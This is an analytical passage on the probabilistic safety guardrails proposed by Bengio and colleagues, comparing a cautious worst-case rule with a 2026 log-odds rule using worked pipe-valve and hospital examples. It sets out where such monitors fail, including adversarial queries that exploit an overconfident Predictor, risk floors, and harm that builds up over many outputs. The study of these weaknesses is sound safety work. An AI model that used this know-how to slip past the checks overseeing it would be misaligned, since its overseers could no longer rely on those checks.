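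Before the system releases an output, the guardrail obtains two estimates from the Predictor. Both are probabilities of a harmful event H that the designers have specified. One, p, applies if the system releases the output, and the other, b, if it withholds it. The guardrail withholds the output if the log-odds of harm would rise by at least a margin m:

log[p / (1 − p)] − log[b / (1 − b)] ≥ m

Bengio and colleagues call this margin α, but it differs from the plausibility threshold α in the cautious rule. The 2026 α limits how much an output may add to the risk, so it works more like the rejection threshold C, and it can be greater than 1.

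The 2026 rule replaces the maximum over hypotheses with posterior averages, which both p and b approximate. The Predictor can estimate them directly or with the help of an *Explainer*, a component that proposes relevant statements whose truth is unknown. The Predictor judges how likely these statements are, and the system averages over the results. Bengio and colleagues correctly note that a hazardous reading of a safety rule automatically pushes the estimate toward withholding, though how far depends on the weight of that reading. The 2026 paper does not cite the August 2024 paper on the cautious rule.

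Comparing log-odds changes how much dilution matters. A margin of log 10, or about 2.3, blocks an output that multiplies the odds of harm by ten or more compared with withholding it. In the worked example with five hypotheses, the average risk was about 3.5%, so a guardrail with C = 0.05 allowed the action. If withholding carries a risk of 0.1%, the action multiplies the odds of harm by 36, so the 2026 guardrail blocks it.

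The next table shows how much weight a hypothesis needs to block an output by itself at this margin. It assumes that harm is certain under that hypothesis if the system releases the output, and that the release makes no difference under all the others.

| Risk if the system withholds the output | Risk at which the guardrail blocks it | Weight the dangerous hypothesis needs |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | About 10 in a million | 0.0009% |
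| 0.1% | 0.99% | 0.89% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 53% | 47% |

When the background risk is low, this rule can be stricter than the cautious rule with α = 0.03, which ignores a lone dangerous hypothesis with a weight of 0.0009%. But the rule then depends on very small weights, which are hard to estimate. When the background risk is already 10%, the rule can allow an output even if a hypothesis with a weight of 40% predicts certain harm.

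Bengio and colleagues treat every probability below a small floor as equal to that floor, which keeps the log-odds finite. The guardrail therefore can't distinguish between risks at or below the floor. If the floor is 0.001, an output that raises the risk from one in a million to one in a thousand counts as adding no risk.

### Safe according to the posterior

The main safety theorem of 2026 concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Here, a Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every output. Both probabilities of H come from the exact posterior rather than from the true hypothesis.

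If hypothesis 4 in the worked example is true, the action's risk is 60%, but a perfect Predictor still gives the average risk of 3.5%. If withholding the action carries an average risk of 1%, taking it raises the odds of harm less than fourfold, so a guardrail with a tenfold margin allows the action. Under the theorem, this is not a failure of the Predictor. The cautious rule's guarantee, however, applies to the risk under the true hypothesis.

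An advantage of aiming at the posterior is that more computing power should bring the Predictor closer to it without any new data, because the prior and the existing data determine the posterior.

The proof sorts possible Predictors into groups with about the same training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let K be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. The chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is then at most K × R. For example, if R were one in a million and K were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a thousand. In practice, nobody can compute either number directly, so the theorem is only as convincing as the arguments that both are small.

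Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a serious harm usually requires many coordinated underestimates. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 important messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

The paper gives this figure only as an illustration. The theorem does not assume independence, but the figure does, and the assumption matters a great deal. If a Predictor failed to consider that a certain kind of reassurance makes vulnerable people worse, that gap could produce all 10,000 errors. The relevant share might then be closer to 1% than to 10 to the power of −20,000. Researchers could test the claim that R is small by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many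 would refute the claim, but it could still be false if they found none.

The Predictor is *epistemically cautious* if, for every level ρ, its failures at that level become vanishingly rare as training continues. It fails on a question if it reports a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior probability is above ρ, or if it makes the corresponding mistake for probabilities near 1. With ρ = 0.02, for example, reporting a 0.5% risk when the posterior risk is 3% is a failure. Epistemic caution follows from Bengio and colleagues' assumption that training makes errors of any fixed size rare, because every failure is an error of more than ρ/2.

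Despite its name, this condition allows a Predictor to report less than the worst case. In the worked example, a Predictor that reports 3.5% satisfies it, even though a plausible hypothesis puts the risk at 60%. The condition also gives little protection against large relative errors in small probabilities. With ρ = 0.02, reporting a risk of one in a billion when the posterior risk is just under 2% doesn't count as a failure, though it shifts the log-odds by almost 17. A guardrail based on log-odds therefore needs the condition to hold for a ρ about as small as the risks it compares, and the proof does not show how much training that would take.

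Bengio and colleagues recommend choosing a stricter margin to allow for approximation error, and withholding outputs when uncertainty is large. They leave to future work a method for estimating that error, which could be used to adjust the margin automatically. The failures also become rare only among the questions that come up in use. An agent that searches for questions on which the Predictor is overconfident could make such questions common, and the paper excludes adversarial queries from its scope.

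The other condition, *guardrail adequacy*, is the assumption that, according to the exact posterior, the guarded system stays within the limit for its entire deployment. Even with a perfect Predictor, outputs that each pass the check could together cause too much harm. For example, if each output raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and these increases add up, a risk that starts at one in a million grows to about 2% after 100 outputs. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume guardrail adequacy for each kind of harm and each way of using the system.

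Readers who doubt that K is small can rely on a simpler result in the paper's first appendix. If the Predictor converges to the posterior and the guardrail is adequate, the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. But this result does not rule out a dangerous Predictor before training has gone far enough.

### Missing and spurious hypotheses

Every version of the guardrail has to approximate the posterior. In February 2024, Bengio distinguished three errors a neural network can make when approximating it. The network can miss a hypothesis that deserves substantial weight, give weight to a hypothesis that the data don't support, or find the right hypotheses but give them slightly wrong weights. He expected further training to reduce errors in the weights, and confidence intervals to account for the errors that remained.

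Both rules underestimate the probability of harm when the network omits a dangerous hypothesis. If it omits hypotheses 4 and 5 in the worked example, the average falls to about 0.13% and the cautious estimate to 0.2%. Lowering the plausibility threshold doesn't help, because the guardrail can't include a hypothesis that the network omits.

A training program can check a spurious hypothesis against the data and lower its weight, but it can't check a hypothesis it hasn't found. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared this problem to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, which measures the height of one spot at a time. Patterns in the terrain may suggest where to look, but only visiting every spot would guarantee finding every mountain.

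Bengio's remedy is to explore more widely during training, by also drawing hypotheses from a generator that tries unlikely ideas, and to include every published theory. A published theory has a short description because a hypothesis can cite it instead of restating it, and citing one of ten million works takes only about 24 bits. Bengio argues that the system would then miss only theories that people have also missed.

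This works better for general mechanisms than for particular facts. The engineering literature covers how cracks grow in pipes but not whether this pipe is cracked, so the guardrail still has to combine the published theory with the local evidence and recognize that the combination is plausible.

Bengio also intended to use the same posterior to propose actions and to check them. An agent built this way could still cause an accident through ignorance, but it could not exploit a danger the guardrail had missed, because it would have missed the danger too. This protection disappears when the guardrail checks a separate AI system, one of the main uses proposed in 2025. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks.

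Spurious hypotheses mostly lead to unnecessary refusals, especially under the cautious rule. Suppose an action has a 0.1% risk under all five hypotheses in the worked example, but the network adds a spurious one that predicts harm with certainty and gives it a weight of 4%. The average rises to about 4.1%, so a guardrail with C = 0.05 still allows the action. With α = 0.03, the cautious estimate rises to 100% and the guardrail refuses.

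Bengio was less worried about spurious hypotheses than about missing ones, but spurious hypotheses also take weight away from real ones. Suppose the network gives half the total weight to a spurious hypothesis that predicts almost no harm. The weight of hypothesis 4 then falls from 4% to 2%, which puts it outside the plausible set at α = 0.03. The cautious estimate for the original action drops from 60% to 0.2%, while the average falls by about half. A spurious hypothesis can therefore make either rule too lenient, and it can lower the cautious estimate far more than the average.

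### Searching while an action waits

The cautious rule also needs more computation at run time. A trained network can produce the posterior average in one pass, whereas the cautious rule requires searching the set of plausible hypotheses before approving each action. Bengio proposes training a network for this search as well, so that most of the computation happens in advance.

It is uncertain how well this scales. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that their intended methods had been tried only on short, domain-specific theories that a network much smaller than the leading AI models could generate. The 2026 paper is theoretical and lists approximating the posterior efficiently as an open problem.

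Averaging also benefits from a search, because a network's first answer to an unfamiliar question may be poor and attackers can look for prompts that exploit its errors. The 2025 design therefore lets the system spend more time on a difficult question. It generates explanations chosen to reduce its uncertainty about that question, then revises its estimate. The guardrail can also reject a query if it detects a possible loophole.

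The Explainer has a similar function in the 2026 design. It proposes statements that help answer the question, not necessarily the most alarming plausible explanation. If it never proposes that the pressure sensor might be broken, the averaged estimate may not reflect that danger. Designers could combine the two approaches by having the Explainer also search for plausible ways harm could follow. The guardrail could then average over what the Explainer finds, using the original weights, so that a more thorough search would improve the estimate without turning it into a worst case.

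### When refusing does harm

A guardrail that checks only the risk of acting can make a bad situation worse. Suppose the pressure in a pipe is already too high. Opening a relief valve has an 8% chance of injuring someone, but leaving it shut has a 30% chance of causing a burst. A guardrail with C = 0.05 blocks opening the valve. The 2026 guardrail compares the two risks and allows the valve to be opened because that lowers the log-odds of harm.

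The comparison is limited because Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an output is the conservative choice and has no consequences. Where withholding carries its own risk, they say the threshold needs separate analysis. For an AI agent that acts in the world, they call for a conservative default action or policy to replace whatever the guardrail rejects. The 2025 paper suggested handing over to a simpler AI that is guaranteed to stay within narrower limits.

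The cautious rule needs a safe default even more than averaging does. Suppose the pressure gauge may be faulty. If it is working, opening the valve has a 2% chance of causing harm and leaving it shut has a 30% chance. If the gauge is faulty and the pressure is normal, opening the valve has a 20% chance of causing harm, because workers are near the outlet, and leaving it shut has a 1% chance. As long as both hypotheses are plausible, neither choice passes the cautious rule at C = 0.05.

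If the controller has to choose anyway, following the worst-case rule means opening the valve, which has a worst-case risk of 20%, compared with 30% for leaving it shut. The choice is the same even if the gauge has a 90% chance of being faulty. In that case, though, the average risk is about 18% for opening the valve and about 4% for leaving it shut. When both options are dangerous under some plausible hypothesis, the worst-case rule therefore doesn't use information that averaging does, namely how probable each hypothesis is.

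The system's earlier actions can also increase the risk of withholding an output. If hospital staff come to rely on an AI system for drug doses and stop checking them, withholding a dose recommendation becomes dangerous. The check on each output takes that reliance as given, so the high background risk makes a risky recommendation look more acceptable. The limit for the whole deployment would include this harm, because it compares the system with one that never released any output. But the check on each output does not enforce that limit, which holds only if the guardrail is adequate.
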